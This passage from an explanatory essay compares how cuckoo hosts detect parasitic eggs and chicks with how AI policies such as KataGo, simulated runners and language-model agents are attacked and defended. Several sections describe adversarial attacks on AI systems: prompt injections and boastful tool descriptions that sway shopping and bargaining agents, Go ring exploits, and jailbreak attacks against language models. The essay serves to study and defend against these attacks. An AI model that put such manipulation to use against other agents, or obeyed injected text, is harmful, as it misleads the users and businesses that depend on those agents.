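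*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similar human-feedback training and architectures as possible reasons. However, much of the correlation comes from how error is measured. Each error is the model's forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0 and is the same for every model. If the events happened half the time, even two models that chose their forecasts at random, independently of each other, would have highly correlated errors. With a mean forecast of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the outcome would contribute 0.25 to the variance of each model's errors and the forecast only 0.0625, so the errors would correlate at 0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.8. Real forecasts are better than random, which reduces this effect, so the models probably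 do share some errors, but the raw correlation can't show how many.

Shared mistakes still matter when many people use different models for the same task. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Much of the gap may be fair, since every model should give a poorly matched applicant a low rank. But an applicant who found a phrase that these models overrate could improve their chances at many firms at once.

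None of this directly measures whether a trick that works on one model also works on another. Two models can miss the same exam questions and still fall for different tricks. The shopping and bargaining experiments come closer because they tested several models on the same cue. Their results are mixed. A boast in a tool's description swayed every model that Faghih and colleagues tested, but the position that models favored in a shop or a list differed from model to model. Prompt injections and strange bargaining tactics worked on some models and hardly at all on others.

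A seller could therefore expect confident praise to work on many models, but would have to learn separately which position each model tends to choose. Similarly, in Go, the general plan of attacking a ring of stones worked against far more programs than the adversary's specific way of carrying it out.

### Copies, methods and data

The simplest way for language-model agents to share a weakness is to run on the same model. Thousands of products from different companies may do so, and buyers can't always tell when they do. Kim and colleagues found that Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Two Llama models, one built on the other, did so for 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the Google and Writer models, but agreement that close suggests a common origin. A company that used one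 of them to check the other's work would catch very few errors.

An exploit that works on one copy of an agent may fail on another if their owners have given them different instructions or tools. If the copies have the same instructions and tools, p stays close to its original value and n is the number of copies.

The effects of shared methods are harder to separate from those of shared data. Go provides the best evidence that a shared method can be enough to produce a shared weakness, because the transformer and KataGo learned from entirely separate games. Language models from the same company may share data, a training method, starting weights or all three. Ilyas and colleagues' work on photographs gives some reason to suspect that shared data contributes, because two networks trained on the same pictures are likely to pick up the same faint but informative patterns.

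A small experiment could help show whether a shared weakness comes from the training data or the training method. Researchers would train four language models, one for each combination of two methods and two sets of text with no documents in common. They would then develop an attack on one model and try it on the other three, with and without adjusting it. If the attack worked on the model trained on the same data but not on the one trained with the same method, the data would be the more likely cause.

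The attack might also work on all four, because a cue that is useful nearly everywhere can produce the same weakness in agents that share neither training nor data. People praise good products in almost any large collection of text, so two models could learn to trust praise even if they were trained on entirely different texts. House wrens and great tits may share a weakness for a similar reason, since in both species a chick that calls more is usually hungrier.

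## How hosts defend themselves, and why many do not

A host can stop a brood parasite before it lays, while its egg is in the nest or after its chick hatches, but the host loses more at each stage. A warbler that drives off a cuckoo loses only time. A cuckoo that manages to lay has usually already taken one of the warbler's eggs. By the time a cuckoo chick is a few days old, it has thrown out everything else in the nest, so a warbler that deserts it saves only the remaining weeks of feeding and perhaps the chance to start a new brood.

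### Attacking the adult

Reed warblers attack cuckoos near their nests but mob hawks from a safe distance. They stop attacking cuckoos once their young have left the nest, when a cuckoo can no longer harm them. Davies contrasts such hosts with species that cuckoos can't use, because they nest in holes or raise their chicks on seeds. These species show little aggression towards a stuffed cuckoo and rarely reject odd eggs, which is good evidence that both defences evolved in response to cuckoos.

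*Fatal mobbing and attack of the common cuckoo by its warbler hosts* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2022) documents an attack by several Oriental reed warblers on a female cuckoo, which died of her injuries. Earlier reports had attributed such deaths to drowning or cold after the cuckoo fell into water.

Cuckoos are less likely to lay in the nests of pairs that mob them, according to *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*. In the same experiments, reed warblers became more likely to reject a foreign egg only if they had evidence of a cuckoo both at their own nest and at a neighbour's. Pairs that mobbed were no more likely to reject an egg than the others (2 of 10 against 3 of 8), but these samples are too small to rule out a large difference. Aggressive pairs may still be worth the risk to a cuckoo because they probably make good foster parents, as *Aggressive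 hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry* suggests.

### How odd an egg has to look

A bird that finds an unusual egg in her nest can err by throwing out one of her own or by keeping a foreign one. Her own eggs vary somewhat, so no rule avoids both mistakes entirely. The acceptance threshold is the degree of mismatch above which she rejects an egg. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of distinguishing signal from noise, shows where that threshold should lie.

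Rejecting is the better choice when the chance that the egg is foreign, multiplied by the cost of keeping a foreign egg, exceeds the chance that it is her own, multiplied by the cost of losing it. If p is the parasitism rate, she should reject when:

P(appearance | foreign) / P(appearance | own) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of rejecting own egg / cost of keeping a foreign egg)

The left side is the evidence ratio, which is how often a foreign egg looks like this one divided by how often one of her own does. Suppose losing an egg is a quarter as harmful as raising a cuckoo, which is roughly true for a bird that loses one of her four eggs instead of all four. The evidence ratio then has to exceed about 1.2 at a parasitism rate of 17.3%, and 8.1 at a rate of 3%.

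If 10% of foreign eggs but only 2% of a host's own have a certain odd look, the evidence ratio for that look is 5. An egg with that look is about 51% likely to be foreign at the higher parasitism rate, so the host should reject it, but only 13% likely at the lower rate, so she should keep it. The best rule depends on how common impostors are, as it did for the agent deciding whether to check for them.

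An egg that appears before a warbler has started laying can't be hers, and Davies reports that reed warblers reject even well-matched model eggs at that stage. Cuckoos lay after the host has begun her clutch, and they do so in the afternoon, when warblers are more likely to be away. Warblers rejected model eggs more often when researchers added them at dawn, when the warblers themselves lay.

Davies and his colleagues estimated what it costs a reed warbler to reject a cuckoo egg that resembles her own. In 30% of attempts she picks the wrong egg. If the cuckoo's egg is there, it stays and she loses everything. In the other 70% she removes the cuckoo's egg but cracks half an egg of her own on average. A bird that tries to reject when there is no cuckoo egg sometimes throws out her own eggs for nothing. The payoffs, in surviving eggs, are:

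| | No cuckoo egg | Cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 4 | 0 |
| Reject | 3.6 | 1.75 |

Rejecting is worthwhile only if cuckoos parasitise more than about 19% of nests. (Without rounding, the second row begins with 3.64 and the threshold is 17%.) At Davies's study site in the English fens, cuckoos parasitised 22% of nests in 1985 and 9% in 1986. The rate across Britain was 6%. The warblers accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs, and at these rates of parasitism most of that acceptance seems sensible.

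When the researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers rejected well-matched eggs 56% of the time. Cuckoos sometimes visit a nest only to inspect it. If a visit always meant a cuckoo egg, the warblers would have done better to reject every time.

### Moving the threshold

At Wicken Fen, Davies's main site, parasitism fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same years, the share of nests where warblers rejected poorly matched model eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies calculates that this change was too fast to be genetic, so individual birds were probably adjusting to the risk. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* followed the fen until 2012 and found that the warblers' defences kept tracking the cuckoos' decline. The researchers measured mobbing by placing a model cuckoo on the nest rim and counting bill snaps and rasping calls for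 five minutes.

A single encounter with a parasite's egg can make a host much more likely to reject another odd egg. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, gave American robins a 3D-printed egg that looked either like a cowbird's or like a robin's. A day later they removed the egg, if the robins hadn't, and added a deep blue one, which robins reject about half the time. Robins given the cowbird-like egg rejected the blue one in 18 of 23 nests, compared with 9 of 20 for those given the robin-like egg. In the formula, one cowbird egg is a reason to raise p, and a higher p lowers the evidence needed to reject the next odd egg.

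The grey bushchat, a cuckoo host in southern China, showed an even larger shift. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, found that bushchats rejected a blue model egg in only 1 of 18 nests. Bushchats that had just thrown out a white finch egg rejected the same blue model in 6 of 11. But this second group received the blue egg later in incubation, after more time to learn what their own eggs looked like. The robin experiment avoids this problem because both groups received the blue egg after the same delay.

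A host's response to foreign eggs can change even when its threshold for rejecting them does not. Ye and Yang (2026), in *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, put white finch eggs into the nests of green-backed tits in China. The females accepted every egg while they were still laying, but rejected 15 of 16 once they began to incubate. The likely reason is that the tits cover their eggs with moss until the clutch is complete. The moss probably hides the eggs from predators, but it also keeps the tits from seeing the foreign egg.

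Other hosts don't seem to adjust at all. Ye and Yang cite studies of isabelline shrikes and European blackbirds that found no change over the season, and *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* reports the same for azure-winged magpies. A bird may also recognise a foreign egg but not eject it. In another cuckoo host, birds that inspected their eggs more often were more likely to recognise a foreign egg but no more likely to eject it, according to *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*.

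Xu and colleagues also modelled how learning affects the evolution of hosts and parasites. In their model, a host compares the two largest eggs in her nest. The more the largest stands out, the more likely she is to discard it. If she discards one, she becomes stricter with her second clutch. Moderate learning led to stricter inherited thresholds. It also led to parasite eggs that matched the hosts' more closely, unless parasitism was very common. If learning had too strong an effect, hosts threw out too many of their own eggs and the inherited threshold became more lenient again.

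### Egg signatures

Once a parasite's eggs match the average host egg, a stricter threshold for rejecting eggs mostly makes hosts throw out their own. Hosts can escape this problem if each female's eggs look alike but differ from other females' eggs, a pattern called an egg signature. A parasite that copies one female's signature will match few of the others. The idea is more than a century old, and *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* traces it to Charles Swynnerton's studies of egg rejection in south-eastern Africa.

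The fork-tailed drongo is a hard test of this defence, because the African cuckoo copies its eggs almost perfectly. Both species lay eggs that range from white to reddish brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched. Lund, Dixit and colleagues studied them in southern Zambia for *When perfection isn't enough* (2023). They found cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of 196 nests, and sometimes overlooked one until it hatched. The true rate was probably higher, since drongos may have removed the worst matches before the researchers found the nest.

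Lund and colleagues first measured how good the mimicry was. They used a model of bird vision to compare the average background colours of cuckoo and drongo eggs. The eggs differed by 0.12 "just noticeable differences" in colour and 0.56 in brightness, and a drongo should be unable to see a difference below 1. The markings matched too, except that they covered slightly more of the cuckoos' eggs. A statistical classifier that used both colour and pattern assigned about two-thirds of the eggs to the right species, where guessing would get half.

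They then replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with an egg from another drongo, as a stand-in for a cuckoo's, and watched for four days. Where possible, the researchers chose eggs that looked like the drongo's own. They estimated that drongos would have accepted only about 10 of 114 randomly chosen eggs, too few to show where the threshold lay. The drongos rejected 76 of the foreign eggs and accepted 38. In six nests the drongos threw out an egg of their own, and in two of those they threw out the foreign egg as well.

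Lund and colleagues used these trials to model how the chance of rejection rises with the mismatch between two eggs. They paired real cuckoo eggs with real drongo eggs at random 1,000 times, and the model predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. To find out how much of this was due to signatures, they then assumed that every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg. The predicted rejection rate fell to 35.9%. Drongos can therefore reject nearly all cuckoo eggs even though the mimicry is almost perfect on average, because a cuckoo's egg rarely matches the eggs in the particular nest where she lays it.

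The 93.7% figure is a prediction based on only 28 cuckoo eggs, from a model that explains about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. The difference between the two predictions is more reliable than either figure, since both come from the same model.

If the estimate is about right, a female African cuckoo that lays 20 eggs a year would have 1.26 accepted. Only a fifth of drongo nests survive predators and other mishaps, so she would raise one chick every four years. The same calculation gives 5.4 chicks a year for a common cuckoo. African cuckoos are nevertheless fairly numerous. Lund and colleagues suggest that they may live long enough to make up for raising so few chicks each year, or that cuckoos keep moving in from places with less careful drongos.

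### Why several traits beat one

A drongo can't rely on any one feature to reveal a cuckoo's egg, because no feature differs much between the two species. But a particular cuckoo egg will usually differ from a particular drongo's eggs in something. The measure of mismatch that best predicted rejection combined five features of the markings, such as how many there were and how much of the shell they covered:

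D = √[(h₁ − c₁)² + (h₂ − c₂)² + … + (h₅ − c₅)²]

Here h₁ to h₅ are the measurements of the drongo's own egg and c₁ to c₅ are those of the foreign egg. Suppose a drongo's eggs score 3 for number of markings and 2 for coverage. One cuckoo egg scores 7 and 2, and another scores 3 and 6. If the other features match, both are a distance of 4 from the drongo's eggs, but a drongo that checked only the number of markings would miss the second egg.

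The squares also make a drongo's eggs harder to forge, because they prevent one mismatch from cancelling another. A cuckoo egg with too many markings can't make up for it by having too little coverage. Combining cues doesn't give warblers the same protection, because they add call rate to mouth area, and a cuckoo chick's rapid calls can make up for the missing mouths.

There is moderate evidence that drongos combine traits in this way. A model using the combined distance explained 29.6% of the variation in rejection, compared with 27.2% for a model that treated three traits separately, and it also did better on a standard statistical comparison that allows for the number of terms. In the three-trait model, the number of markings accounted for about half of the explained variation, so drongos may give that trait extra weight.

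Having varied eggs can partly make up for being less able to recognise a parasite's egg. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared host species of the cuckoo finch, an African parasite. Tawny-flanked prinias had the most varied eggs and were the least precise at telling parasite eggs from their own, while red-faced cisticolas had the least varied eggs and were the most precise. In simulations, the two defences worked about equally well. A host that already rejects most parasite eggs with the help of one defence gains little from adding the other.

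Laying eggs of distinct types may be an even better defence. The zitting cisticola, another of the cuckoo finch's hosts, lays six types of egg, with a blue or white background and dark speckles, pale speckles or pale blotches. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped eggs between nests. The cisticolas rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of 38 of the same type. They accepted 40% of all foreign eggs, compared with about half in three related hosts. By chance, 42% of the eggs in the experiment matched the host's type. If the six types were equally common and eggs arrived at random, only a sixth would match, and cisticolas with the same rejection rates would accept about 17%.

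Zitting cisticolas also threw out fewer of their own eggs than the other hosts did. Dixit and colleagues see this as a challenge to the long-standing expectation that a recogniser can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. That expectation still holds for a bird that changes her threshold while the eggs stay the same. Cisticolas make fewer errors of both kinds because few eggs fall between types, so a threshold placed in the gap seldom produces either error. They still have almost no defence against a parasitic egg of the same type as their own.

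### Feeding a chick that looks nothing like their own

Some hosts reject eggs that differ only slightly from their own, yet feed a cuckoo chick that grows to several times their size. Arnon Lotem proposed an explanation in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993). Suppose a bird learns what its eggs and chicks look like from the first ones it sees in its nest. This works fairly well with eggs, because even a parasitised nest usually contains several of the bird's own. But a common cuckoo chick is alone in the nest after a few days. A bird whose first nest contained a cuckoo would learn that its chicks look like cuckoos and reject its own chicks from then on.

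A simplified version of the argument compares a bird that learns in this way with one that accepts every chick. Each breeds twice. A brood is worth 1, deserting a cuckoo chick is worth b, and the parasitism rate is p. Learning helps if the first nest is free of cuckoos and the second is not, for an average gain of:

(1 − p) × p × b

It does harm if the first nest has a cuckoo and the second does not, for an average loss of:

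p × (1 − p) × 1

The parasitism rate appears in the same way in both, so it cancels. However common cuckoos are, learning benefits the host only if b is greater than 1, that is, if deserting a cuckoo chick is worth more than a whole brood. It can't be worth that much if the cuckoo has already destroyed the brood and desertion saves only time. This also explains why most known cases of chick rejection involve parasites that grow up beside the host's own young, since the parents can then learn from their own chicks and still have a brood to save.

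Host birds can learn the wrong template, at least for eggs. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced every egg in inexperienced hosts' first clutches with model eggs, and the birds later rejected their own eggs.

Lotem's argument is weakest in assuming that hosts must learn what their young look like. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that in many hosts, first-time breeders already reject foreign eggs, and that age usually makes no difference. If birds can inherit the ability to recognize their young, they don't risk learning the wrong appearance from a cuckoo. But the evidence on age is mixed, as *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* found that older hosts discriminated more finely than first-time breeders.

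Grim also describes small Australian songbirds called gerygones that do reject cuckoo chicks. Two research teams filmed parents picking up live little bronze-cuckoo chicks in their beaks and throwing them out of the nest. In one study, the parents did this almost as soon as the cuckoo hatched and made no mistakes, so they saved their whole brood. The samples were small, and the other study recorded mistakes. A related gerygone in New Caledonia usually ejects cuckoo chicks within 24 hours. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* argues that the parents probably go by sight, because chicks take three or four days to develop a begging call with a definite structure. The gerygone's chicks have dense white down, while the cuckoo chick's down is sparser and more bristly.

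Gerygones may have evolved this defence because they accept the cuckoo's eggs, which are dark and hard to see in their domed nests. A host that rejects most cuckoo eggs seldom meets a cuckoo chick, so it needs stronger evidence to reject one. If cuckoos lay in 20% of nests and the host removes 90% of their eggs, only 2% of nests will hold a cuckoo chick. With the same cost ratio of one quarter, the likelihood ratio needed to justify rejection rises from 1 for the egg to about 12 for the chick. Grim calls this the rarer-enemy effect. It could explain the gerygones' defence, but it can't be the main reason that reed warblers accept cuckoo chicks, because they also accept most cuckoo eggs.

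A host could detect a cuckoo chick without recognising its face or voice. Grim points out that a host could desert a chick that needs feeding for longer than its own young ever do. The host could also respond to behaviour that only a cuckoo chick shows, such as pushing eggs out of the nest.

Superb fairy-wrens have a defence that avoids Lotem's problem. Diane Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues reported in 2012 that mothers call to their eggs, and that the embryos learn a note from this call and use it to beg after they hatch. Parents feed or abandon the brood depending on whether they hear the right note, according to the team's summary in *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk*. Because the mother supplies the cue, the parents don't have to learn what their young are like from whatever chick is in the nest.

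The note works like an egg signature in sound. Bronze-cuckoo chicks already beg much like fairy-wrens in general, so a note that differs from nest to nest helps parents tell them apart. But a cuckoo embryo in the same nest is exposed to the note too, so the defence works only as long as cuckoos learn it less well than fairy-wrens do. It often fails. Discover's *Fairy wrens teach secret passwords to their unborn chicks* cites earlier work by Naomi Langmore in which only 40% of fairy-wrens abandoned nests with a cuckoo chick. Sonja Kleindorfer, one of Colombelli-Négrel's co-authors, suggests that parasitism may rise and fall as wrens get better or worse at recognising the note and cuckoos at copying it.

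### Lag or equilibrium

Biologists have two main explanations for why hosts accept parasites. Under the evolutionary lag hypothesis, a host would benefit from rejecting parasites but hasn't yet evolved the ability. Under the equilibrium hypothesis, rejecting them would do the host more harm than good, so acceptance may continue indefinitely.

The dunnock is a good candidate for lag. It lays plain turquoise eggs but accepts the cuckoo's pale brown, densely spotted egg, although Davies notes that cuckoos in Britain parasitise it about as often as hosts that reject. A threshold set too high can't easily explain this acceptance. Even if one dunnock egg in a thousand looked like the cuckoo's, the evidence ratio could be close to 1,000, and at a parasitism rate of 3% it would need to be only about 8 to justify rejection. Cowbird hosts in the Americas also fit the lag hypothesis, since species with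 a long history of parasitism reject more than those cowbirds have reached recently.

Reed warblers that accept a well-matched egg at a parasitism rate of 6% fit the equilibrium hypothesis much better, because under Davies's payoffs they would lose by rejecting it. Rejection can also be physically difficult. The Jacobin cuckoo's egg looks nothing like its host's, but it is twice as large and has a thick shell, so the host can neither lift it out nor puncture it. *Do well-integrated species of an inquiline community have a lower brood predation* gives this example in discussing why ants tolerate intruders. In Australia, a long breeding season gives hosts more time to try again after losing a brood, so a cuckoo does them less harm.

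Some parasites may punish hosts for rejecting their eggs. A "mafia" parasite returns to the nest and destroys the brood if its egg is gone. In the model of *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, hosts that face this retaliation evolve to accept some parasitism. The model does not show how many real hosts face it.

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave a general reason to expect hosts to fall behind, which they called the life–dinner principle. When a fox chases a rabbit, the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner, so natural selection acts more strongly against slow rabbits than against slow foxes. The cuckoo is in the rabbit's position. A cuckoo that fails to fool its host dies in the egg or as a chick, while a host that is fooled loses one brood and may breed again.

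The rare-enemy effect adds to the imbalance. Every cuckoo descends from an unbroken line of cuckoos that fooled a host, but many hosts never meet a cuckoo. At a parasitism rate of 6%, a warbler that nests five times has about a 73% chance of never finding a cuckoo egg. If she never finds one, a gene for better recognition would not help her, and it would harm her if it sometimes made her throw out her own eggs.

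Both ideas concern the strength of selection on each side, which doesn't determine which side wins. The drongos are well ahead of their cuckoos, even though a cuckoo has far more to lose from each encounter. Parasitism is common there, so the enemy isn't rare, and any drongo that lays unusual eggs has an advantage until cuckoos evolve to match them.

A defence can also outlast the threat that produced it. Green-backed tits reject more than 90% of foreign eggs during incubation, although nobody has recorded a cuckoo parasitising them. Ye and Yang suspect that the tits' ancestors were hosts. Keeping the defence may do them very little harm, because a white egg is easy to recognise among spotted ones.

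## How learned policies are defended, and how this compares with hosts

A warbler can become stricter after seeing a cuckoo, but a frozen policy stays the same until its developers retrain it or change the software around it. The obvious remedy is to train the policy on the attack that beat it, which is called adversarial training.

### Retraining on a known attack

Gleave and colleagues tried this on the simulated runner that fell over in front of a blocker lying on the ground. They trained one copy of the runner further against this adversary alone, and another against a random mix of the adversary and the normal blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10% against both copies.

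The copy that had trained only against the adversary lost the ability to get past a normal blocker, while the other copy kept most of its skill. But when the researchers trained a new adversary against each retrained runner, the new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, and they could also beat the original runner.

The new adversaries still lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had won without touching it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining protects the runner against confusion, so that an attacker has to physically obstruct it to win. If they are right, retraining helped the runner somewhat, even though it lost just as often.

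Finding one cowbird-like egg makes American robins more likely to reject an egg that looks quite different. The runner, by contrast, seems to have learned only how to deal with one kind of opponent. A general increase in suspicion can protect against attacks the victim has never met, but it also causes more false alarms.

### KataGo's patches

In December 2022, soon after the ring attack appeared, KataGo's developer David Wu set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of ring. KataGo still learned by playing itself, but it also played out fights that almost never came up in ordinary self-play. After a year of this training, it no longer lost to the original adversary.

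Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the patched networks:

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
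| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Wang and colleagues, an earlier team, trained the adversary in the first row. If an adversary's training started from an older adversary, its compute figure includes the older one's training.

The patches did have an effect. The ring adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the patch had made other shapes unreliable. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games.

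But the attack with the larger ring took only 293 GPU-days of further training, because it started from an existing ring adversary. That would cost about $3,500 at the invented price of $12 a GPU-day used earlier. The attack's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped.

A person who can defend against one ring attack can almost certainly defend against all of them, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger. KataGo didn't learn this general rule even after training on many examples. It was like a host that had learned to reject spotted eggs and then met a cuckoo that laid plain ones.

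KataGo has changed a good deal since these tests. The project released its first network of a larger type in May 2024 and a major software update in April 2025, and has since added transformer networks. Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network of the older type because the larger ones would have required changes to their software, so their results don't show how KataGo's 2026 networks would do against a new adversary. New adversaries beat every patched network that researchers attacked in 2023 and 2024, and Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved. The newer networks are therefore probably vulnerable too, though attacking them may well take more resources.

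### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Waiting for someone to publish an attack leaves a program exposed in the meantime, so Tseng and colleagues tried to run the arms race between attacker and defender in advance. Starting from the 2022 network, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it wouldn't forget how to play ordinary Go.

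In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the current adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating earlier adversaries, because its training data included games from every round. Each new adversary then changed the ring slightly. One put a very large group inside it, several used a small group at the edge of their own territory, and the last built a compact diamond.

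The last adversary won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the adversary and all its predecessors used 26% as much compute as training KataGo.

A real attacker would probably see only the finished program. To imitate this, the researchers took an early adversary that didn't yet use rings and trained it against only the final KataGo. It still learned to attack rings, as Wu points out in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. It leaves many of its own stones one move from capture, then threatens to cut a connection in KataGo's ring. When KataGo protects the connection, it uses up the ring's last liberty and loses the whole ring. With less than 5% of KataGo's training compute, this adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another new adversary, which opened its games by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

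The nine rounds therefore protected KataGo against new adversaries when it searched enough. Relying on that protection would be risky, because progress in training an adversary is hard to predict. The original ring adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search. The last adversary's 42% win rate also proves that the final KataGo can be beaten at 65,536 visits.

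### Why a cheap defence can still lose

Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days on defence and 5,114 on attack, an average of 31 GPU-days to learn to resist a known attack and 568 to find the next one. Defence took less compute, but a developer can't train against an attack until someone has found it.

Suppose an attack has N variants, each of which takes A GPU-days to find and D to patch, and a patch works on only one variant. A developer who wants to fix them all before release pays:

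N(A + D)

An attacker needs only one variant that the developer missed, so the attack takes A GPU-days. If N is 50, an invented number, the averages above give about 30,000 GPU-days for the developer and 568 for the attacker. The developer's total is slightly more than the 28,296 GPU-days it took to train the final KataGo, including the adversaries it practised against. The attacker doesn't have to guess which variants are left, because an adversary trained against the finished program is rewarded only for the ones that still work.

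In practice, the effort per variant won't stay constant. Some patches will cover several variants, and the last few variants may be much harder to find. But the formula shows why Tseng and colleagues recommend research into more efficient ways of finding attacks. These would help attackers too, but developers would save more effort because they have to run the search N times and an attacker only once.

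### Training against the worst opponent

When a policy practises against the latest adversary, both sides can also cycle through strategies without either becoming harder to exploit, as can happen in self-play at poker.

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the attacker should learn much faster than the victim during training. Suppose the victim in rock-paper-scissors throws rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. The attacker immediately finds its best reply, paper. The victim then shifts slightly from rock towards scissors, and the attacker again finds its best reply. Because each shift is so small, the victim stops moving towards scissors as soon as overusing scissors becomes its biggest weakness. It ends up throwing each move close to a third of the time, so no opponent can gain much against it.

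Liu and colleagues proved that this works for a certain class of policies. Averaged over the training run, the victim's exploitability comes within any chosen margin δ of the lowest possible value. When both sides learn step by step, the victim's steps are proportional to δ⁸ and the attacker's to δ⁴. For a margin of 0.1, ignoring constants, the attacker's steps are 10,000 times larger than the victim's.

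The proof covers policies that store a separate set of probabilities for every situation, as in a table. The number of training steps it requires grows with the number of situations, and Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so the proof offers no practical guarantee for a program like KataGo. The method still did well in tests. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, it lowered the victim's exploitability more steadily than training both sides at the same speed did. In simulated sumo, new attackers did worse against victims trained this way than against victims trained by self-play or ordinary adversarial training.

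In cooperative games, a victim learns nothing from an adversary that refuses to help. Lauffer and colleagues require every adversary to be a sensible partner for some agent, and they also used this rule to train more robust agents. They tested these agents in a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour but can't see each other. One attack looked for any partner with whom the victim scored badly, while the other also required that a different agent do well with that partner.

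| How the victim trained | Normal score | Lowest-score attack | Comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against the lowest-score attack | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against the comparison attack | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

An agent trained against the comparison attack lost only 0.05 of its normal score and was far harder to exploit. Without the sensible-partner rule, these training methods did very badly, with normal scores of 0.13 or less.

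Lauffer and colleagues also trained pairs of agents to develop different strategies in the kitchen game Overcooked. In the layout where a self-play cook scored 240 with its own copy and 4.6 under attack, these agents scored 240 both with their own copies and with each other. This is strong evidence that they had stopped depending on one convention, such as both cooks moving clockwise. Their score with each other isn't directly comparable with the 4.6, because neither partner was trying to make the other fail.

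Developers can also vary the environment along with the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MAESTRO that picks opponents and environments in pairs, because an opponent that is harmless in one environment may be dangerous in another.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that training a language model together with an attacker model made it much less likely to produce harmful text when attacked. Three standard attack methods, which adapt to the model they target, succeeded 45% to 62% of the time before this training and 7% to 25% of the time after it. With an earlier method of joint training, two of the three still succeeded 37% and 40% of the time, so the details of the training matter a great deal. The tests covered only attempts to get past a model's refusals, and a model that resists these could still overpay in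 a purchase.

### One attacker is too weak a test

Testing a policy against only one attack can be misleading. The self-play agent that Lauffer and colleagues tested in the coin game looked almost perfectly safe against the lowest-score attack, but it scored 0.16 against the other attack.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied this problem by running 2,328 trained attackers against each simulated robot, where earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200. The attackers differed in their learning rates and other training settings. Each attacker slightly altered what the robot observed, which an opponent in a game can't do directly, but the lesson about testing should apply there too.

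The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defence mostly differed from those that worked best against another. One defended walking robot normally scored 5,781. The strongest attacker of one type reduced its score to 4,701, which on its own would suggest a very good defence, but the strongest attacker of another type reduced it to 1,624.

Andam and colleagues also warn against judging a policy by its average result, which can hide a single attack that always works. They recommend reporting the worst result, or the average of the worst few percent of results.

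Protection against one kind of problem often doesn't extend to another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on teams of agents that controlled robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Teams that coped well when all their actions were slightly disturbed could still fail when a single member received faulty observations. Similarly, reed warblers reject some foreign eggs but feed any chick in the nest.

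The researchers also found that better training settings alone improved robustness by an average of about 35%. Having all members of a team share the same network, a common practice, could reduce robustness.

### What robustness costs in ordinary use

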